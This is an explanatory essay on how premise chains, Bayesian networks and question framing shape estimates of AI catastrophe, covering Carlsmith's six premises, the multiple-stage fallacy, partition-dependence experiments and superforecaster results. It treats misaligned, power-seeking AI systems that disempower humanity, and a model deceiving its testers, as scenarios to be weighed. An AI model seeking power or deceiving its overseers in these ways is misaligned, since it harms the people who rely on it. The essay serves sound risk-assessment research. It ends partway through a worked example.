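# Bayesian networks, conditional question trees and averaged framings in estimates of AI catastrophe

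## What is a premise chain, and how can its framing change the answer?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers estimate the probability of one from judgments about the steps leading to it, such as whether a dangerous kind of AI system becomes possible, whether people deploy it, and whether anyone can stop it once it misbehaves. The simplest way to combine these judgments is a premise chain, an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of successive premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

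Premise chains suffer from framing sensitivity, which means the answer can change when someone describes or divides the same event differently, even though the evidence is the same. To address this, some analysts draw a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables in which several causes can affect one outcome. Forecasting researchers have built conditional trees, which link nearer-term questions to a single long-run outcome. Others average the answers from competing framings. Whether these remedies help depends on what goes wrong in a chain, much of which is sound.

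### The chain rule and Carlsmith's six premises

The conditional probability P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B supposing that A is true. The probability that A and B both happen is then P(A) × P(B | A). With more events the pattern continues, and mathematicians call it the chain rule:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

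The rule doesn't require the events to be independent. The conditional probabilities account for any dependence between them, so it matters a lot that people estimate these probabilities accurately.

The best-known premise chain about AI comes from Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers a disaster in which AI systems that seek power in ways their makers never intended permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Its premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They also make and carry out plans (agentic planning), using models that represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or losing power over humans (strategic awareness).

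| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
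| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. He gave premise 4 as much as 65% because it is conditional on premises 2 and 3, and if those hold, developers are probably building systems that would misbehave and are under pressure to deploy them anyway. He didn't go higher partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. Premises 3 and 5, at 40% each, lower the result most. Without those two factors, the product would be about 32%.

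He warned readers not to rely on the figure. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall probability had risen above 10%.

### Turning the premises round

Carlsmith's description is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe happens only if every listed condition holds. On a disjunctive framing, catastrophe happens if any one of several things goes wrong, so survival requires all of them to go right. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, the probability of disaster can't be higher than that of any single condition on a conjunctive model, and can't be lower than that of any single condition on a disjunctive one. Both models are simplifications,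 since a real disaster might result from conditions A and B together, or from C alone.

One might suspect that the result depends on whether the premises are worded as bad news or good news. For a person whose probabilities are coherent, it doesn't. In an appendix Carlsmith restated each premise as its negation: APS systems won't be feasible (35%); if they are, there won't be strong incentives to build them (20%); and so on through 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six negations is true. To get the total, take the probability that the chain first breaks at each link and add them up:

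0.35 + (0.65 × 0.20) + (0.52 × 0.60) + (0.208 × 0.35) + (0.135 × 0.60) + (0.054 × 0.05) ≈ 0.949

That gives a 94.9% chance of avoiding the catastrophe and a 5.1% chance of suffering it, as before. The results must match because the probability that at least one premise fails is one minus the probability that all of them hold. A conjunctive account of catastrophe and a disjunctive account of escape from it are equivalent, as long as the second is the negation of the first.

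Carlsmith also gave a three-premise version, which drops the requirement of strong incentives. He put feasibility at 65%, the difficulty of alignment at 35%, and catastrophic disempowerment at 20%, and again reported the product as about 5%. The product is closer to 4.6%, which is slightly too low to be consistent with his six-premise estimate. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the three can't be less probable than the six. The two ways of dividing the question give answers that differ by about half a percentage point, and choosing probabilities to the nearest five points can easily produce a gap that size.

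The near-agreement between Carlsmith's versions is also only weak evidence that framing had no effect on him. He wrote that he had tried to make the numbers consistent, so their agreement is mainly a check on his arithmetic. He also doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Three ways in which framing still matters

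If a person's probabilities are coherent, reversing a question or splitting it into premises doesn't change the answer. But people estimate these probabilities one question at a time, and they may judge the pieces differently from the whole. Carlsmith raised this problem himself: if someone is generally reluctant to call any premise very probable, each added premise lowers the final number. To end at 50%, a person needs to average about 89% per premise over six premises, about 94% over twelve and about 97% over twenty-four. At some point the required numbers start to look immodest, and a person who lowers them for that reason changes the answer without having learned anything about AI. Experiments are needed to show how strongly people do this when a question is split differently.

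Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noticed a similar effect in his own estimates. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he first went through the three-premise version and chose 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He expected to get a lower number from the six-premise version, tried it, and got 69%. He had put strong incentives at 100%, so by his own estimates the two versions described practically the same event. The evidence was also the same both times, so the eight-point difference came from how he divided the event into premises. He noted that he made both sets of guesses quickly, and one person's two attempts don't establish a general rate.

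A different error comes from routes that the list leaves out. For any catastrophe,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, and every premise true) + P(catastrophe, and some premise false)

and a premise chain supplies only the first term. The second is the leak probability, the probability that the outcome occurs by a route the model does not list. Carlsmith accepted that his product was for this reason a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, though nothing about it looked attractive. Someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power all the same. He proposed adding a percentage point or two for such cases and called the adjustment unprincipled. Soares also held some extra probability for them, mostly for unintentional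 deployment and for odd violations of one clause or another.

The leak, meaning the probability of catastrophe when at least one premise is false, depends on how the premises are worded. If "strong incentives" means more than a billion dollars of annual investment, fewer futures count toward the leak than if it means more than a hundred billion. Tightening the definition lowers the product and raises the leak by the same amount, so the total stays the same only if the estimator adjusts both. Carlsmith warned that overly precise premises can artificially slim down the scenarios they are supposed to cover.

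People also fail to condition on earlier premises. They judge premise 5 as they would judge it today, when the question is about a world in which premises 1 to 4 have already come true. In that world, misaligned AI systems would have done a trillion dollars of damage, and whatever allowed that to happen (weak institutions, say, or very rapid progress in capability) might well allow worse. Soares similarly argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between the two. Raising its probability from 40% to 80%, with nothing else changed, would double the product from about 5% to about 10%. In the extreme case, six premises that each have a probability of 50% and always come true or fail together have a joint probability of 50%, but multiplying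 them as though they were independent gives 1.6%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who co-founded MIRI, collectively called these errors the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a wiki-style reference site, recounts his example, in which the statistician Nate Silver argued in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass through six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's reasoning then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

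Plenty of people were surprised by Trump, and a low advance probability may have been reasonable, but the later conditional probabilities were probably wrong. Silver seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade, facing the final stages, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten the field four times. Understanding conditional probability doesn't prevent this mistake, because people revise their views much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. The article also argues that people forget alternative routes and drift towards middling probabilities, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to keep adding stages, and Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology."

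The example does not support so strong a claim. The chain rule holds for every coherent set of probabilities, so the multiplication itself cannot be the mistake. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (that future doctors could revive a person frozen after death) as an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right. He had left out alternative routes because the ones he knew of seemed very improbable to him, such as revival of the physical body, which he put under 0.1%. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine having reached the later stages, and that his first version had gone wrong by accumulating "other reasons" for failure until they came to 75%.

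Kaufman argued that breaking a large uncertain question into steps helps because it makes people think about the steps. Businesses do this routinely when they estimate what share of visitors will end up buying something, and he reported that it works much better than guessing the share directly. The comparison gives only limited support to Carlsmith's estimate, because a business can usually count how many people get through each step and correct itself the next month, while Carlsmith had nothing to count. Silver's forecast is also limited evidence against the method, since it is a single case and Yudkowsky picked it because it had gone wrong. Kaufman rightly asked for more examples of the method succeeding and failing.

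Soares put the objection to Carlsmith in its most general form. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on every premise, *n* conjunctive premises push the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between those two values and close to their geometric mean (about 4.4%), and Soares worried that the number reflected the format more than the subject. The coincidence is suggestive at most, since Carlsmith's six numbers ranged from 40% to 95% and he gave reasons for each.

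Soares's better point was about the appendix, which restated the premises as negations. This didn't reassure him, because catastrophe still required every premise to hold. He wanted a conjunctive account of survival alongside the one of catastrophe, so he sketched one in which humanity survives to 2070 only if there are at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

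The estimates of 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival can't both be right, because together they leave out 72.5% of the probability. In the missing futures, some of Carlsmith's premises fail and so do some of Soares's conditions, and neither list establishes whether people survive. Carlsmith had treated nearly all such futures as safe, but under the survival list they count as fatal. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that humanity surely has some chance with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. This disagreement is about AI and institutions, so rewording the premises won't settle it. The choice of list still matters because it determines whether futures that nobody has described count as survival or catastrophe by default.

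Carlsmith also held that some arguments can't be split into premises however one likes. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, really does require several unlikely events, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. In his view an argument has some "true conjunctiveness", and the skill lies in bringing out all of it without adding more. If an underlying factor drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. He also cautioned that an estimate with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide real conjunctions. This seems right, but it gives no procedure for telling when an argument has been divided correctly, which Carlsmith called a matter of "discriminating taste".

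### The same error in the other direction

People usually cite the multiple-stage fallacy to argue that an estimate is too low. Reluctance to give high probabilities can just as easily push an estimate of catastrophe up. Suppose there are six conditions, each of which deserves a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, and a cautious person gives each one 0.8.

| | Each condition at 0.9 | Each condition at 0.8 |
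|---|---|---|
| Probability that all six hold | 53% | 26% |
| Catastrophe, if catastrophe needs all six | 53% | 26% |
| Catastrophe, if survival needs all six | 47% | 74% |

In the 0.9 column, the two estimates of catastrophe differ by six points. This difference isn't an error, because the two rows make different claims about how the world works. The misjudgment moves each estimate by 27 points, in opposite directions, and leaves them 48 points apart. The person in the bottom row has assigned 20% to each of six hazards that deserve 10%, though each of those judgments sounds moderate. Whether this caution raises or lowers the final estimate depends on whether catastrophe or its avoidance requires all six conditions.

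Soares himself defends a disjunctive framing, so the reversed objection applies to him. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) above 90% within our lifetimes. It lists more than a dozen things that must go right, under three headings: the state of the world, technical alignment, and the conduct of the organisations that get there first. Soares anticipated the objection that this was the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, largely because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that survival is therefore more probable than the product of the separate chances. He wrote that adding problems to the list cannot push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about that competence.

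This is a good answer to the charge of mindless multiplication. It also means that the long list contributes less to the 90% than it seems to. The figure depends mostly on one judgment, that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent at handling AGI than it was at handling the pandemic. A reader who disagrees with that judgment has little reason to go through the list item by item.

Omissions can also bias an estimate in either direction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from a taxonomy of ways humanity might survive. This type of estimate calculates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It is therefore conjunctive, like Carlsmith's, and reluctance to give high probabilities will lower it in the same way. But omitting a route to safety from the list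 of survival stories makes the estimate too high, whereas omitting a route to disaster from Carlsmith's list makes his too low. In a survival-story estimate, the errors from omitted stories and from reluctance to give high probabilities therefore partly offset each other, by an amount that can't be determined from the final percentage.

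## Do people give different probabilities when a question is split differently?

Soares answered Carlsmith's question twice, and his answers differed by eight points, but he was only one person and he expected a gap. Psychologists have made similar comparisons with groups who had no such expectation. They describe one event in two ways, give each description to a different group, and compare the answers. Both groups have the same evidence, so a consistent difference must come from the description.

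### Branches missing from a fault tree

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system could fail, with the failure at the top and branches leading down to its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew several versions of a tree for a car that won't start and asked people to judge how much each branch contributed. Some versions left out branches that others showed. The trees also had a branch for "all other problems", so people could still account for the missing causes by giving that branch a larger share.

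Fischhoff and his colleagues found in *Fault Trees* that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out" of a tree. As an invented example, suppose that people who see the full tree put 40% of failures under three particular branches and 10% under "all other problems". People who see the tree without those three branches should then put 50% under "all other problems". If they put only 15% there, the other 35 points have gone to the branches they can see, which makes those branches look more important than they are.

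Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Dividing a branch had a larger effect. People judged the same cause more important when the tree presented it as two branches instead of one.

The first result suggests that estimates of the leak probability, such as the percentage point or two that Carlsmith proposed adding to his product, may be too low. The people in the car experiment were judging a familiar machine with a limited number of parts, and they still made too little allowance for what was missing. Someone judging AI catastrophe has to allow for routes that perhaps nobody has thought of, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

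### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains the divided branch. On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total support:

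P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory also assumes that support can grow when someone spells a description out. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

If "an electrical fault" has a support of 4 and "some other fault" has a support of 6, the electrical fault gets a probability of 40%. Replacing "an electrical fault" with "a flat battery or a faulty ignition" reminds people of causes they had overlooked and makes the ones they had in mind more vivid, so support might rise to 5 and the probability to 45%. If people judge the battery and the ignition in separate questions, each might have a support of 3 against 7 for everything else. Each then gets 30%, which adds up to 60%, compared with 40% when people judged an electrical fault as a single event.

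Spelling out the alternative has the opposite effect, because it increases s(B). Listing ways humanity might survive should therefore lower people's estimates of catastrophe, and listing ways it might die out should raise them, even if everyone already knew of every item.

Swapping A and B leaves the same two quantities in the formula, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Carlsmith's restatement of his premises as negations was therefore unlikely to reveal a framing effect. Changing the number of parts an event is split into is more likely to reveal one.

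Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was larger when people judged probabilities rather than frequencies ("how many cases out of 100?"), and when the evidence was compatible with several of the hypotheses at once. Such evidence is common in AI risk. For example, a report that a model deceived its testers fits both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, and a person who judges the two separately may count it in full for both.

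### The pull towards equal shares

Support depends on what a person knows about an event, but the number of categories in the question also affects the probability they give, whatever they know. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) showed that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares among the categories they are given. This is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen propose that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives each of *k* categories a probability of 1/*k*, and then adjust too little for what they know.

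A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *q* be the probability a person would give on the evidence alone, and *w* the weight they leave on equal shares:

stated probability = (1 − w) × q + w/k

Suppose someone's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, and *w*, the weight they give to an equal split across the boxes on a form, is 0.3. If the form has two boxes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will put the chance of catastrophe at 22%. If it has four boxes and three of them are kinds of catastrophe, those three answers will add up to 29.5%. If three of the four are kinds of safe outcome, catastrophe will get 14.5%. The form's designer can therefore roughly double or halve the reported risk by choosing which outcome to split, without writing anything false.

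The size of *w* can be estimated from a large replication. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered report whose text dates from February 2025, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies in which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated partition dependence in 2003. In a registered report, researchers submit their methods and planned analysis for review before they collect any data. The original studies had between 42 and 144 participants, all students. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 American adults online and randomly assigned each to one of two wordings.

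The two wordings differed only slightly. Some participants gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day.

| Event | Mean answer, yes/no wording | Mean answer, wording that suggests all the alternatives | Equal share of the alternatives | Implied *w* |
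|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse conference of seven teams | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is one of five named days | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% | 0.47 |
| A job candidate receives the offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% | 0.31 |

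The last column, which is not from Ding and Feldman, is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between 50% and the equal share. It assumes that everyone adopted the categories their wording suggested. On that assumption, the weight ranges from almost zero to nearly a half, so no single correction would suit every question.

All five differences go in the predicted direction, including the one about the five named days, where the equal share is above 50% and the wording should raise the answer. But the difference for IBM is small enough to be chance, and the one for Michigan passed only one of two statistical tests. Most of the effects were weaker than in 2003, and one disappeared. In the original study, 23% of students chose a gamble on a share price over a guaranteed payment when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested many. In the replication,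 the figures were 21% and 24%.

The job question is the most relevant to AI because the participants had some evidence, an excerpt from the candidate's letter of recommendation. Even with this evidence, the median answer was 70% with one wording and 50% with the other.

Ding and Feldman also asked every participant for the probability that each event would *not* happen. On average the two answers added up to about 100%, as support theory predicts, except for the IBM question in its many-alternatives wording, where they added up to about 94%. This test was easy to pass because the two questions always came together in the same order, so participants could simply subtract their first answer from 100%.

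Letting people answer with a range does not help much either, because the range can still be centred on the wrong number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability, and their ranges also depended on how the question was split.

The formula suggests a partial remedy. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that some technology arrives in the 2040s. She could ask people two separate yes/no questions, one for the probability that it arrives before 2040 and one for the probability that it arrives before 2050. If both answers contain the same w/2, subtracting the first from the second removes it. The difference is (1 − w) times the probability of arrival in the 2040s, which is too small but no longer depends on how many decades the form lists. *Interior Additivity and Subjective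 Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a linear model of this type and explores a related property, with the aim of reducing partition dependence.

### Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

Dividing a question more finely can make people's answers more accurate. Someone who has seen no weather forecast should give Sunday about a one in seven chance (14%) of being the hottest day of the week. Ding and Feldman's participants gave a median of 24% with the yes/no wording and 15% with the wording that suggested seven days. For the five named days, where the right answer without a forecast is 71%, the medians were 60% with the yes/no wording and 71% with the seven-day wording.

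Equal shares happen to be correct for days of the week because the days are alike in the relevant respect. Nobody has a reason to think that two branches of a tree about AI, such as "sudden takeover" and "gradual loss of control", are equally probable. If an analyst divides one of them in two, the equal shares change even though nothing in the world has changed.

The accuracy of a premise chain also depends on how the errors combine. Suppose an estimator multiplies six probabilities, each wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If all six are too high or all six are too low, the product is wrong by a factor of about 3. Someone whose direct guesses are usually wrong by a factor of 2 would therefore do better with the chain in the first case but not in the second.

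Kaufman's business is well suited to splitting a forecast into steps because it can measure each step separately. Silver's forecast about Trump, who went on to win the nomination, seems to have been poorly suited to it. Silver wrongly expected Trump's support to fade, and that one mistake lowered his estimates for all six stages, so splitting the forecast made it worse.

Splitting a question helps when people know more about the pieces than about the whole. Carlsmith's premises are mixed in this respect. There is a fair amount of evidence about whether companies will have incentives to build capable systems, but hardly any about whether misaligned systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Making the latter a separate premise doesn't add any evidence about it.

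### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave Carlsmith's report to a group of superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-term questions. They reviewed its arguments and put their own probabilities on its premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. These were the group's aggregate answers in May 2023:

| Premise, by 2070 | Superforecasters' aggregate | Running product |
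|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

Their aggregate for all six premises being true was 1%, nearly five times the product. Even if the 1% was rounded up from 0.5%, the aggregate would still be more than double the product.

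This gap may come from people contradicting themselves. Someone who has written 5% for one premise and 25% for another may feel that 1% is already very small and not check whether multiplying all the premises gives a lower number. But a group can produce the same gap even when every member is consistent. For example, three forecasters might judge two premises. Ann gives them 20% and 80%, Ben gives them 80% and 20%, and Cal gives both 20%. Their own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median forecast is 16%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, a quarter of the median forecast. The product of arithmetic means can also differ from the mean of the products.

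The superforecasters' individual answers are public, so anyone can multiply each person's answers together and see how much of the gap remains. Until someone does, the difference between 0.2% and 1% is poor evidence of a psychological bias. It is much better evidence that an analyst who fills in a model with a group's median answer to each question can get a result that few members of the group would accept.

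These forecasters did not stay near 50% on every premise, which Soares had worried people would do. Under the formula for equal shares, a yes/no answer can't fall below *w*/2 whatever the person believes, so an answer of 5% means that *w* was at most 0.1, well below the 0.31 implied by the job question. But the survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, which may have made the forecasters wary of it.

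Most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith was about substance. Multiplying their probabilities for the first three premises gave twice his figure, and multiplying those for the last three gave about a fiftieth of his. They thought dangerous systems were more likely to be possible, but that people were far more likely to contain them. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

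In a supplementary set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. This is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's premises, but the two figures are compatible because the deadline is 130 years later and the definitions differ. To measure the effect of splitting the question into six premises, Good Judgment would have needed a second group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by 2070 without seeing the premises.

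### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect in the literature on extinction came from changing the form of the answer, without splitting the event. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters for probabilities of various threats to humanity. The tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveyed 912 college graduates. In a follow-up, they showed members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

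| Median answer from the public | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. For comparison, the superforecasters in the tournament gave a 0.38% probability of extinction caused by AI and the specialists gave 3%, which is a difference of a factor of eight.

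The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from 40% when people answered in percentages to 50% when they answered in odds. The public seems to have had a fairly stable opinion about how much of the danger comes from AI but almost no opinion about how large the danger is, so the 2% figure for AI extinction mostly reflects the survey's format rather than the public's view.

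In the follow-up, however, people both answered in odds and saw some very improbable events, and either change could have lowered their answers. A better test would use four groups, one for each combination of answer format (percentages or odds) and examples (common or rare).

It is unknown whether experts would shift as much. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the tournament's results, an FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

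### What to expect when someone fills in a tree or a network

These experiments lead to fairly definite predictions. If a tree omits a route to catastrophe, its author will put too little probability under "other". If it has more categories for catastrophe than for safety, the total probability of catastrophe will be too high. If the answers are given as percentages, estimates of very small risks will tend to be too high.

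A Bayesian network has a further weakness because people must estimate the probability of each effect under each state of its causes. Suppose someone believes that B has a probability of 90% if A is true and 10% if A is false. If they give a weight of 0.3 to an equal split between B and not-B, they will write 78% and 22%. This reduces the influence of A on B from 80 percentage points to 56. Along a path of three such arrows, the influence of the first variable on the last is the product of the three influences, so it falls from 51 points to 18. People who fill in a network by hand may therefore make its variables look more independent than they believe them to be, which undermines one of the main reasons for drawing a network.

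How strongly this applies to AI forecasters is less certain. Fox and Rottenstreich tested students, Ding and Feldman tested the general public, and the events were about cars, weather, sport and jobs. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience, but they studied how people divide money and choose between options, not how they judge probabilities. By contrast, Ding and Feldman cite a 2020 study in which experienced human-resources professionals still spread their choices of job applicants across whatever categories the form used.

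An AI researcher may know a great deal about how models work without ever having found out whether a 5% estimate of catastrophe should have been 1% or 20%. A mechanic, by contrast, learns which faults are common because cars come back to the garage. If expertise protects people from framing effects by giving them feedback, it won't protect AI researchers much here. It might protect them if what matters is having already thought about the question and settled on an answer, but that answer may depend partly on the framing they met first.

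The laboratory experiments also don't test what Carlsmith did, which was to estimate a chain of premises, all of which must hold. Fault trees and weather questions split an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and people's probabilities for the alternatives add up to too much. With a chain of premises, the suspected error is the opposite, that people give each premise too low a probability. Support theory explains the first error well. The evidence for the second is mainly the arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares and a few examples. The superforecasters, the best-documented group to have estimated such a chain, showed little sign of the timid, middling answers that would be expected if those arguments were right.

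## How does a Bayesian network or influence diagram differ from a chain?

Carlsmith's estimate needed only six probabilities because a premise chain follows a single branch of a probability tree, the one where every premise holds. The full tree splits in two at each premise, depending on whether the premise is true or false. The first premise needs one probability. The second needs two, one if the first premise is true and one if it is false. The third needs four, and so on, so the full tree for six premises needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities.

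Those six numbers are enough to calculate how likely the chain is to break at each link, but they don't cover what happens after a break. For example, they don't include the probability that someone builds and deploys an APS system even if developers have no strong incentive to build one. Carlsmith therefore had to add the leak probability by hand.

Filling in all 63 numbers would give the full joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false premises. Hardly anyone could do this well. The joint distribution of *n* yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, and according to the textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation*, most of them are very small and belong to combinations of events that an expert can't sensibly think about. A Bayesian network describes the same distribution with far fewer numbers, as long as some of the variables don't affect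 each other directly.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node. An arrow from A to B makes A a "parent" of B, and the arrows can't form a loop. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states.

Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian networks*, uses the example of a fire alarm. Fire and tampering can both set off the alarm, and fire also causes smoke. The alarm makes people leave the building, and their leaving leads to a report. The alarm has two parents, so its table has four rows:

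| Fire | Tampering | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 99% |
| No | Yes | 85% |
| No | No | 0.01% |

Fire and tampering have no parents and need one number each. Smoke, leaving and the report have one parent each and need two numbers each. The whole network needs 12 numbers, whereas a full joint distribution over its six yes-or-no variables would need 63.

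The saving comes from the arrows that are missing. There is no arrow from fire to leaving, because in this example people leave only when they hear the alarm. If you already know whether the alarm sounded, learning that there is a fire doesn't change the probability that they leave. Leaving and fire are then conditionally independent given the alarm. In general, once you know the states of a node's parents, the only other nodes that can tell you anything more about it are its effects and their effects. The probability of any complete combination of states is therefore a product with one factor for each node:

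P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the chain rule with the irrelevant conditions deleted. Under the full chain rule, the last factor would be the probability of a report given all five other variables, but in the network it is the probability of a report given only whether people left. According to *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, if no node in a network of *n* variables has more than *k* parents, the number of probabilities grows in proportion to *n* × 2ᵏ, whereas the full joint distribution grows as 2ⁿ. With 20 variables and at most three parents each, the network needs at most 160 numbers, while the full joint distribution needs more than a million.

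Leaving out an arrow between two nodes assumes that neither directly affects the other, and that assumption can be wrong. People who smell smoke may leave before the alarm sounds, in which case the network needs an arrow from smoke to leaving and two more numbers. If every pair of nodes had an arrow between them, the network would need all 63 numbers. Darwiche says that people building a network rarely think about conditional independence. They draw an arrow wherever they see a direct cause, and he thinks they are quite good at this. That seems right for fire alarms but less obviously so for AI, where researchers still disagree about what would cause what.

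### A shared cause

A small invented example shows what a network does for an estimate of AI catastrophe. It has three variables:

- H: alignment is hard. The probability is 0.5.
- M: developers deploy a misaligned system. The probability is 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it isn't.
- F: attempts to correct such a system would fail. The probability is 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't.

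H has an arrow to M and an arrow to F. There is no arrow between M and F, so they are independent once you know whether alignment is hard. Suppose that catastrophe happens if M and F are both true. Alignment is either hard or not, so there are two terms to add:

P(M and F) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.29

Now suppose someone uses a chain with two premises, M and F, and leaves out H. The overall probability of M is 0.5, and that of F is 0.4, halfway between 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives 20%, nine percentage points too low.

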